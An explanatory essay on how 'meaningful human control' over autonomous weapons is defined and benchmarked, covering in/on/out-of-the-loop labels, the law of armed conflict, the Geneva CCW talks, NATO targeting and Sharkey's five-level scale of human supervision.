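# Benchmarks for Meaningful Human Control over Weapons and How Different Parties Read Them

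## Autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and enemy radars. Since 2013 governments, campaigners and lawyers have argued about how much control people must keep over them. They usually frame the issue as "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough control over the use of force. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding how much is enough. Researchers, campaign groups and diplomats have proposed benchmarks for this, which are published standards for judging whether people really control a particular weapon.

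### How the weapons work

An autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a pattern of sensor data such as a heat signature, a shape, or a speed and direction of travel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the person who switches the weapon on does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know when or where it will strike. That person chooses only a kind of target, an area and a period of time.

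The Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself while a sailor watches and can stop the gun. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it and explodes. It finds enemy radars by their signals, and no human approves the particular radar it strikes, as the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). A newer version can search for up to nine hours.

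Selecting a target and attacking it are the weapon's *critical functions*. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already picked is not autonomous in this sense, and neither is software that only recommends targets to an officer. An autonomous weapon does not have to be sophisticated, and the ICRC counts a landmine as a crude one.

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes, but the leading candidates are similar. The US Department of Defense defines the weapon by what the operator does. Its 2023 wording, quoted by the defence news site DefenseScoop in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the Phalanx qualifies even when a sailor is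 watching it. Diplomats in Geneva have added the verb "identify" in their draft *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. The addition could matter in borderline cases such as landmines, which may not identify their targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human control by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the international campaign organisation Human Rights Watch, set out the labels. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it does both without any human input or interaction. A Phalanx firing automatically under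 supervision has a human on the loop, while a Harpy has a human out of the loop once it is launched.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are much too coarse for judging a weapon. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the US military's use of AI, acknowledges their appeal. They describe simply how people relate to automated processes, and it is reassuring to find a person somewhere in or on the loop.

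The phrase "in the loop" covers both an officer who studies a building for an hour before ordering a strike and someone who approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds without looking at them. The British campaign group Article 36 (2015) had the second person in mind when it told members of parliament that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer says to. Supervision varies just as widely, because an operator who has only two seconds to use a veto can do little with it. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem from the start and counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop.

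The labels also leave out where the weapon operates, for how long, and against what. The ICRC compares two weapons. One reacts to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other looks for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, but fleeing civilians may also be driving such trucks. Both weapons could operate with the human out of the loop, but few people would judge them alike.

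Even the line between the labels is unclear. The US directive has a category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Nobody outside the Pentagon quite knows how it interprets the second phrase, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and in theory a drone's computer vision could identify the group. Such a weapon would count as having a human in the loop even though software found the objects it hit. The labels also lack the official standing that people often assume they have. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

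### The law that control should serve

Much of the case for human control rests on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule of *precautions* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

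These rules are hard to turn into a target profile. A civilian truck carrying troops to the front is a lawful target during the journey but probably not the day after. A soldier laying down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it. On proportionality, Article 36 pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that nobody can explain where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies, and that legal scholars and state institutions disagree even about what counts as harm or advantage.

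The ICRC concludes from this that the rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context. With an autonomous weapon, commanders must make that judgement when they activate it, assessing every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it will be active and allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. They can do that only if the weapon is limited to a small area, a short time and a narrow range of targets. Present practice mostly fits these limits. Militaries typically aim these weapons at objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always under live supervision.

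Not everyone has accepted that a human must control each attack. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length, comparing unmanned aircraft that need a human's approval before attacking with those that fire based on their own sensor data. The ministry called moving from the first to the second "only a small technical step" and "entirely legal", provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the law requires only a correct result, which a good enough machine could produce, or requires a human to make the judgement, however accurate the machine. Article 36 takes the view that a human must make it, but conceded that existing treaties neither explicitly ban autonomous weapons nor explicitly require human control over each attack.

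### Three worries

*Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 paper by the Italian scholars Amoroso and Tamburrini, sorts the arguments for human control into three groups.

One worry is that autonomous weapons will carry out unlawful attacks. To respect distinction and proportionality, they would have to perform at least as well as a competent and conscientious soldier. Amoroso and Tamburrini thought this would require solving deep problems in AI and robotics, and pointed to image-recognition systems that make bizarre errors a person would catch at once. Progress since 2019 has weakened this argument more than the others, and machines also do not shoot out of fear or anger. Better software does not so easily remove the ICRC's version of the worry, which is that in war an enemy actively tries to hack and deceive the weapon, and the situation can change after activation in ways the weapon's profile does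 not cover.

Another worry is that nobody may be criminally responsible when a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had chosen it. Criminal courts generally need proof of a guilty state of mind, and the operator, commander, programmer and manufacturer may each truthfully say that they neither intended nor foresaw the attack. One reply is that a human always decides to launch, and the ICRC holds that commanders remain accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful. This reply works well for a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a town, but less well for a careful commander whose weapon does something nobody could have expected.

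The last worry is about human dignity. On this view, the decision to kill should rest with someone the victim could, at least in principle, appeal to as a fellow human being, which is impossible with a machine. This argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, but it barely applies to the Phalanx, which targets missiles.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

Academics who campaign on robot arms control were already warning of a loss of human control in 2010, and the US directive of 2012 also uses the phrase "human control". UNIDIR records that Article 36 added "meaningful", and Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* credits the coinage to Article 36's director, Richard Moyes. On 23 April 2013, Article 36 published the paper that introduced the idea and hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as its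 press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced.

The paper criticised British policy. A month earlier, a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 compared this with the 2011 doctrine note, which described an aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors. If both statements were true, "human control" could mean merely that a person had set the parameters of the mission. A person always does that, so the promise would not exclude any weapon. Article 36 therefore added the word "meaningful" and called for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*. The paper outlined the information, human action and accountability this would require. Others soon dropped "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what people were supposed to control.

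Article 36 wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. States took up its phrase "meaningful human control" far more readily than the ban, and the British position helps to explain why. When asked about a ban in March 2013, the foreign office minister Alistair Burt replied that existing law was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for a ban, but that it remained committed to "effective control" of such weapons. A government in that position could welcome talk of human control without conceding anything.

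The phrase also appealed because officials with no technical training can follow it, as UNIDIR noted, and because using it doesn't require predicting where robotics is going. It also let diplomats avoid the dispute over definitions. A ban has to define what it prohibits, and the British defence ministry at one time reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand higher-level intent, which would have covered no existing weapon, while the American definition covers a gun that navies have used for decades. Diplomats can discuss how much control people have over a weapon without agreeing on whether to call it autonomous. Governments that disagree can also all endorse the phrase because of what Amoroso and Tamburrini call its "constructive ambiguity". Some saw it as an alternative to a ban, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots came to use it as an argument for one, on the ground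 that weapons over which nobody can have such control should be illegal.

Because of the ambiguity, agreement on the words settled very little. The ICRC's summary of its *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reported broad agreement among government experts that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control must remain, but less clarity beyond that. Three years later, Amoroso and Tamburrini still called the requirement little more than an empty box. UNIDIR was less concerned, noting that treaties also prohibit "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. That is a fair precedent, although states have had since the nineteenth century to work out what that phrase covers.

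### The forum in Geneva

States conduct most of this argument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. One protocol restricts incendiary weapons, another bans lasers designed to blind, and a new one could cover autonomous weapons. The parties, now 128, began expert talks on the subject in 2014. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of national delegations, has done this work. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026) reports that the group's task for 2026 was to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. This meant drafting the contents before states had decided whether they would be legally binding.

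Consensus means that a text passes only if no party objects to it. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But at the treaty's review conference in November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, was enough to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the conference instead asked for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to do this. Any wording agreed by consensus, including the text the GGE agreed on in September 2026, has drawn no blocking objection, often because each party could read it in a way it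 found acceptable.

### Scales, lists and legal wordings

A benchmark for human control can be an ordered scale, a list of criteria or a legal wording. A scale runs in steps from full human control to none after activation. The roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale has five steps. A list gives the conditions that control must meet to count as meaningful, such as adequate information for the operator. A legal wording states the standard in a draft treaty or a military directive. The US directive, for example, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

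Each form of benchmark leaves different decisions to the people applying it. They can use a scale to rank two weapons, but must decide for themselves which levels are acceptable. They can use a list to fail a weapon outright, but only after deciding what "adequate" means, and they have no obvious way to compare two weapons that fail on different points. A legal wording can bind governments once they adopt it, but they will then argue over how to interpret it.

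People who write about human control often call it a continuum. Many arrangements lie between a soldier aiming a rifle and a mine lying in a field, each differing from the next by a few more seconds for the operator, a smaller area or a narrower target profile. Control doesn't visibly stop being meaningful at any point along the way, so someone has to choose a minimum and defend it. That choice depends on the worry behind it. Better machines can justify less control for someone who mainly fears mistakes, but not for someone who objects to machines killing people at all.

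## Deciding what to grade: the attack, the weapon or its whole life cycle

Before choosing a minimum level of control, an assessor has to decide what people should control. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), which introduces a UNIDIR study, lists five answers that governments have given: weapons, their critical functions, attacks, the targeting process, and final decisions to use force. This choice can determine the result before anyone applies a scale.

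Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who studies military targeting, gives an example in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on an overcast night with heavy rain. The briefing includes the compound's coordinates, a description and an estimate of the likely civilian harm. The pilot flies within range, the computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The bombs then steer themselves to the coordinates by GPS. The pilot does no legal analysis at any point and probably never sees the compound.

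This strike may well fail if an assessor grades the pilot's control over the bombs, since Article 36 has long held that pressing a button when a computer says to is not enough. It will probably pass if the grade is for the air force's control over the decision to hit the compound, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examined and approved that target beforehand. People chose the target, so the F-16 is not an autonomous weapon in this case, and much ordinary bombing would fail any benchmark that this strike fails.

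### Control over individual attacks

Article 36 originally said that people must control each individual attack. "Attack" is a legal term for an act of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence. Article 36 (2015) told diplomats in Geneva that one attack can include several uses of force but must have limits in time and space.

Article 36 (2016) later explained why the law needs such a unit. The treaty rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people, and an object counts as a military objective only if attacking it offers a military advantage at the time. A person therefore has to judge each objective in the circumstances at the time, and a machine may not go on to another attack until someone has made a new judgement.

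Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, does not accept this argument. She writes in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a weapon need only comply with existing law.

Even those who accept the argument have to decide where one attack ends and the next begins. The Dutch researcher Jonathan Kwik takes up this problem in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), and his employer, the Asser Institute (2024), illustrates it with a puzzle. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. The number of attacks depends on the method of counting:

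| What counts as one attack | Attacks that day |
|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 |
| All shots at the same target | 8 |
| Shots close together in time and space (Kwik's method) | 5 |
| Each activation | 2 |

Kwik's total presumably treats the platoon as one attack and the tanks on separate routes as four.

The number of attacks matters because each one needs its own legal judgement. If every shot is an attack, no autonomous weapon can be lawful, since such a weapon is meant to fire without a person approving each shot. Treating each activation as a single attack means that one judgement can cover whatever the weapon does until someone switches it off. Kwik rejects both extremes as inconsistent with the principles and practice of targeting. Commanders can also use his method to determine how often they must verify targets again, and which strikes they may group together when weighing civilian harm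 against military advantage.

A longer or wider attack weakens control because the commander knows less about what the weapon will meet. Suppose a commander studies a valley at dawn and launches a munition that can search for nine hours. By mid-afternoon, a family may have driven in or the commander may no longer want the target destroyed, but the attack still depends on what the commander judged at dawn. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) describes this as distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to use force and its consequences.

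In addition to size and duration, Article 36 named two things that reduce control: a broader target profile, and surroundings that contain more people and objects matching it. It also accepted that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area on land. A limit in square kilometres would therefore have to differ from place to place.

Article 36 worried most that autonomy would gradually stretch the legal meaning of "attack". If a whole operation counted as one attack, a commander could approve it on its expected overall results even if some of the individual strikes were unlawful. This is a good reason not to rely on a bare promise to obey the law, since the promise becomes easier to keep as the definition of an attack widens. The group kept to this concern in its 2024 proposals for a treaty, where it wanted users to limit both the duration and the area of a weapon's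 operation.

Some lawyers want human control to continue after launch. A briefing from the Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law, calls for "active and constant" control over every individual attack, or at least frequent periodic control. A munition that nobody can contact after launch would fail this test even if its attack were small.

### Grading the weapon itself

An assessor could avoid counting attacks by grading the weapon. States already do something similar, because the 1977 treaty that contains the rules on precautions also requires its parties to review new weapons for legality. But reviewers assess a weapon's normal, intended use rather than individual attacks, and control depends heavily on where the weapon is used. Trabucco points out that attacks in most of the sea, or in uninhabited deserts and forests, do not pose the same risks to civilians as attacks in a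 city.

A grade for the weapon alone therefore depends on assumptions about how the weapon will be used. It can still help a government decide what to buy, provided the assessor writes those assumptions down, but it cannot show that a commander had control over a particular strike.

### Before, during and after the use of force

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, kept the attack as the unit to grade but placed it within three layers of control. Before a war, people design, buy and test weapons and train soldiers to use them. During the war, commanders weigh what they expect a weapon to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, investigators and courts hold people to account.

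Each layer supports the others. Commanders can predict what a weapon will do only if its designers have made it predictable and told them where it will behave as expected. Accountability also gives people a reason to take care beforehand, since they expect to answer for the result.

Control in one layer does not make up for its absence in another, however. Roff and Moyes insisted on control at the tactical level, where forces carry out particular engagements, rather than at the operational level of campaigns or the strategic level of overall war aims. Ordering a campaign does not give a general control over every attack in it. This requirement makes their account much stricter than the three layers might suggest.

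Read literally, the rule may be too strict. In Ekelhof's example, staff at the operational level approved the compound and the pilot did little more than deliver the bombs, so it is unclear who exercised tactical control. The rule is more defensible if it concerns what the person judged, whatever their rank. Approving this compound on current information then counts as judging the attack, but approving "enemy compounds" in general does not.

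Roff has since objected to a different misreading. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she says that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules, never physical control. Nobody physically controls an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. She thinks the hard question is which tasks a commander may delegate. This is consistent with the 2016 paper, which required human judgement for each attack but did not require a person to fire each weapon.

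### Control spread through military targeting

Ekelhof goes further and makes the targeting process the thing to examine. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and attended courses and exercises. NATO doctrine divides the process into six phases, although in practice they overlap:

1. The force commander turns political guidance from member governments into military objectives and limits.
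2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and draw up a ranked list for the commander's approval.
3. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the civilian harm.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units.
5. Units plan and carry out the mission. They find the target, fix its position, track it, run final checks on it (the step called "target"), engage it and assess the result.
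6. Staff assess whether the operation worked and was lawful, and the findings feed into the next round of objectives.

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the fifth phase of targeting, because nobody fires a weapon before then. But people have already made many of the important decisions by that point. They select targets mainly in the second phase, often before anyone has thought about which weapon to use. Ekelhof concludes that selecting a target, one of the two critical functions, need not involve a weapon.

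Her approach covers software that a narrow assessment would miss. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, began by using AI to label drone video that analysts had been watching and logging by hand. Such software fires no weapons, but it can influence which targets reach the commander's list by shaping what analysts see. An assessor who looks only at the weapon could give full marks to a strike in which a person approved a target that software had effectively chosen.

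Some evidence from military operations also supports looking beyond the final decision to fire. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses such operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that attention to this decision alone would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing.

The approach can also lead to a permissive conclusion. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that in many situations armed forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if they followed targeting steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use the weapon.

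Ekelhof's account fits planned strikes best. She leaves self-defence out of her analysis because no elaborate targeting process precedes it, which excludes the Phalanx and similar systems. This is a large gap for anyone grading today's autonomous weapons, because many of them are built to shoot down incoming missiles.

### Designers, commanders and operators

Trabucco also looks for human control among the people who build the weapon. In her Modern War Institute article, she imagines an AI-enabled Reaper drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests permission to strike. With three seconds left the operator is still thinking, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants.

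She thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because a planner had allowed the drone to strike by itself in remote areas and developers had set the limits of its behaviour. An operator may also respond differently to a screen showing a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy than to one showing a 5 per cent chance that it isn't.

Trabucco develops the life-cycle argument in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Developers choose the training data and design the interface. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and can restrict its area, targets and time. Operators can guide it, watch it and stop it, but they get tired, trust the machine too readily or cannot keep up with it. She suggests they may have the least control of anyone. Some governments prefer this view. The principles described in the Lieber Institute's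 *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) also call for human responsibility across a weapon's life cycle.

In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control by designers. *Tracking* requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, however much software lies in between. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to be in a position to understand what it can do, and to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its behaviour. An operator who can stop the weapon but does not know why it behaves as it does would not meet the tracing condition, though a designer might.

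A two-tier account of control joins these conditions to Ekelhof's. The operational tier is the planning that limits where, when and against what the weapon may act. The design tier ensures that the weapon follows its users' intentions within those limits. If the weapon kills civilians, but no more than planners had accepted, investigators should start with the planners. If it kills far more, they should examine whether designers made it responsive enough. On this account, a highly autonomous weapon could still be under meaningful control. The account is weakest for ground weapons in fast-changing situations, where prior planning settles less and more depends on the design.

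### When nobody judges the strike

Spreading control over many people may leave nobody able to judge the particular strike. The German research institute GIGA warns that no one person may then understand or control the system well enough to be legally culpable. Trabucco's Reaper example shows how this could happen. Everyone had some control, but the developers didn't know about the vehicle, the planner had approved a type of situation, and the operator hadn't decided to attack.

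The tracing condition does not fully solve this. A designer could understand a weapon's capabilities perfectly and know nothing about the street where it fires two years later. Earlier decisions also go out of date. Ekelhof mentions a hospital that fighters use as a command centre and then leave. A week later local people may be moving back in, and even a careful approval from the week before would not protect them.

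Ekelhof, who considers the whole life cycle, warns that each stage can limit the decisions made at later stages, and that accountability may disappear if armed forces add autonomous technology without thinking this through. Trabucco, who also considers the whole life cycle, explicitly declines to claim that all the stages together amount to meaningful control.

Article 36 argued in its 2016 paper that information about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings can come from many people and machines, but must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. It saw the decision to activate the weapon as the natural point for this, and as the place where an investigation would begin. Roff and Moyes similarly held whoever most directly ties the parts together primarily accountable, without excusing the organisations behind that person.

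This seems right, and an assessor can still keep most of the wide view. The F-16 strike can pass because a commander, with legal and intelligence advice, judged that particular compound. With an autonomous weapon, the judgement has to cover every strike it might make, as the ICRC argues, so the attack must be small and short. Control by designers and planners can better inform that judgement but cannot replace it.

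### Questions to answer before grading

SIPRI (2021) organises the legal issues by who must respect the rules, what the rules require, when and where. An assessor can adapt this into questions to answer in writing before opening any benchmark:

- Is the grade for the weapon in general, for one attack, or for the whole process of choosing and striking targets?
- How long can one attack last, how large an area can it cover, and which strikes belong to it?
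- Whose decisions count, and what did each person know about the target, the weapon and the surroundings?
- When did someone last judge the possible targets, and could anyone still stop the weapon after that?
- Who brought the information together, and could that person have explained beforehand why the attack would be lawful?

An assessor comparing two weapons should make the same choices about what to grade for both. Otherwise one may score higher only because the assessor counted its designers' work but graded the other on its operator alone.

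## Grading by who selects the target: Sharkey's five levels

An assessor can grade an attack by who picked the target. The best-known scale for this has five levels, running from a person who thinks about a target before attacking it to a program that picks the target and attacks by itself. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield and a founding figure in the campaign for robot arms control, adapted the scale from research on how people supervise machines.

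### From undersea vehicles to weapons

The older scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. They were interested in *supervisory control*, in which a person gives instructions and checks on progress from time to time while a computer handles the details in between. The computer can do more or less of the work, and their scale has ten levels. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the list in its usual form, which comes to this:

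| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
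| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is programmed to |
| 10 | Decides and does everything without the person |

Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken these levels. In 2000 he, Parasuraman and Wickens refined them by splitting a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another.

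Sharkey and Brehm (2014) published an early version of the five levels for weapons in *Losing control of our humanity*. Roughly, they merged the older levels 2 and 3, merged 4 and 5, and kept the veto at level 6. They also merged levels 7 to 10, which differ mainly in what the computer tells the person after acting. That makes sense for weapons, since telling someone about a missile strike afterwards doesn't help the people it hit.

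More importantly, Sharkey declared some levels unacceptable, whereas engineers using the older scale could choose whichever level suited the job. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) notes, citing earlier research, that full automation is often best for a rigid task with little chance of failure. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) says that describing weapons by level of supervision is meant to make it clearer who commands them and who is responsible.

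### The five levels

The wording below comes from Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short paper written for the Geneva talks. The other columns explain what each level implies.

| Level | Sharkey's wording | Who proposes targets | Who chooses | Who must approve | Who can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" | Person | Person | Person | Person |
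| 2 | "program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack" | Program | Person | Person | Person |
| 3 | "program selects target and a human must approve before attack" | Program | Program | Person | Person, by refusing approval |
| 4 | "program selects target and a human has restricted time to veto" | Program | Program | Nobody | Person, until the time runs out |
| 5 | "program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Program | Program | Nobody | Nobody |

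In 2014, level 1 described a person who "engages with and selects a target" and starts the attack. The later version requires the person to deliberate. A soldier who fires at a sudden movement in the dark meets the 2014 wording, because no program was involved, but hardly meets the later one. This case may lie outside the scale, since Sharkey was writing about weapons that people control through computers. Still, it shows that level 1 is partly a standard for how people think, whereas the other four levels only describe how people share the work with a program.

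### Two kinds of reasoning

Sharkey ranks the levels by whether they allow automatic or deliberative reasoning, a distinction from psychology. Automatic reasoning, which Daniel Kahneman called System 1, is fast and handles well-practised tasks such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis. Deliberative reasoning, which he called System 2, is slow and suits tasks such as making a diplomatic decision.

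Automatic reasoning starts first. People can override it when a situation is new or needs their attention, but deliberating takes up attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it. Sharkey names four ways in which someone judging a target by automatic reasoning alone is likely to go wrong:

- People overlook ambiguity. If something looks as though it might be a legitimate target, they feel certain that it is and do not search for another explanation.
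- They invent causes and intentions. Someone who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may join up the fragments into a story about fighters loading rifles.
- They believe what they are told and look for confirmation. When a computer suggests a target, they tend to accept it, which is *automation bias*.
- They ignore missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile to an observer who has not noticed the wolf attacking his goats.

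Only automation bias, the tendency to accept suggestions, has much to do with computers. A sentry with binoculars could also easily mistake the muckrakes for rifles. The psychology therefore supports giving people time and information at every level, while the specific case against letting a program choose the target rests mostly on automation bias.

### Which levels are acceptable

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, but attaches conditions to it. By the end of the *Guidelines* these have become necessary conditions for meaningful human control in general. The commander or operator should:

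1. be fully aware of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm the attack might do, including by accident;
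5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Sharkey's conditions are demanding. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, who bombs a compound through cloud without seeing it, would fail the condition on awareness, even though no program selected the compound. The staff who studied the compound beforehand might come closer to meeting the conditions, but Sharkey writes of "a commander or operator" and does not explain whether several people can meet them together.

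Level 2, where a person chooses from a program's list, could be acceptable if the person deliberates, including about whether any listed target is lawful to attack. In the 2014 version, the person also had to be able to pick the target whose attack would likely cause the least civilian harm. Sharkey is particularly wary of ranked lists because a hurried or distracted operator will tend to pick the top target.

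Sharkey considers level 3 unacceptable because of automation bias. The main evidence in the *Guidelines* is Cummings's experiment with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators approving the computer's choices became significantly less accurate when those choices were wrong. Cummings also worries that such interfaces can act as a "moral buffer". People who approve a computer's recommendation may feel that the computer made the decision and that they are less responsible for it.

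The line between levels 2 and 3 is the least convincing part of the scale. A list with one target is level 3, and a ranked list that operators always take from the top is little better. An officer might spend an hour examining a single target suggested by a program, consult intelligence staff who work from other sources, and remain free to say no. This officer may satisfy all five conditions, yet the arrangement is unacceptable on Sharkey's scale. Automation bias also varies. Cummings describes research in which people made fewer such errors when they had to justify their decisions, though the evidence on whether training helps is mixed. It would be more consistent to accept level 3 under strict conditions, as Sharkey does with level 2.

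The best defence of Sharkey's line is that an inspector can see from the interface whether it offers one target or several, but cannot easily tell whether a tired officer deliberated. A flat rule against single suggestions would forbid some careful attacks to prevent many careless ones. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often armies would really give officers time to deliberate.

### Why a short veto fails

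At level 4, the program attacks unless a person vetoes the attack in time. Sharkey makes two objections to this, only one of which concerns how long that person has to act.

A short veto period leaves no time to deliberate, so the operator falls back on automatic reasoning and its failings. Sharkey's example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Cummings reports that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. But she also reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training for such a complex system, so the short veto period may not have been the only cause. Better displays might have saved the aircraft even with a ten-second limit, though ten seconds is also very little time to discover that a display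 is wrong.

The other objection is about what happens when the operator does nothing. The law of armed conflict presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. At level 3, an operator who cannot decide withholds approval and there is no attack. At level 4, the same operator has to act to prevent one, so the attack goes ahead if they remain undecided. Allowing more time for a veto would not solve this, because an operator with ten minutes might still be unsure, be dealing with another alarm, or have lost the radio link.

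Level 5 needs a separate argument because it has no operator whose reasoning could go wrong. The *Guidelines* say little more than that level 5 describes an autonomous weapon. Sharkey and Brehm had given fuller reasons in 2014. Shape detection could find a tank on a sandy plain but struggled to tell it from a truck among trees, and thermal imaging could hardly distinguish a tank from a school bus. Weapons that home in on radar were designed on the assumption that the signal came from an anti-aircraft site. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so this part of their case is now weaker. They also argued that recognising a tank correctly does not settle whether attacking it is permissible, which remains true.

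### Where, for how long and against what

The scale ranks how work is divided between person and program. Like the "in the loop" labels, it leaves out the area, the duration and the type of target. A landmine and a Harpy searching for radars over empty desert are both at level 5. Level 4 includes both a Phalanx firing at a missile while a sailor watches and a hypothetical drone that hunts for people in a town and gives its operator ten seconds to object. All four weapons fail under the scale, which doesn't measure how much worse the drone is.

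Sharkey and Brehm noted that air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome complete their work within seconds, so operators can do little more than switch them on and off. Such weapons get no credit on the five-level scale for operating mostly away from civilians. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) keeps the scale, slightly reworded, but lets the required level depend on the weapon's mission, surroundings and way of working. A simpler remedy is always to report the level together with the area, time limit and target profile.

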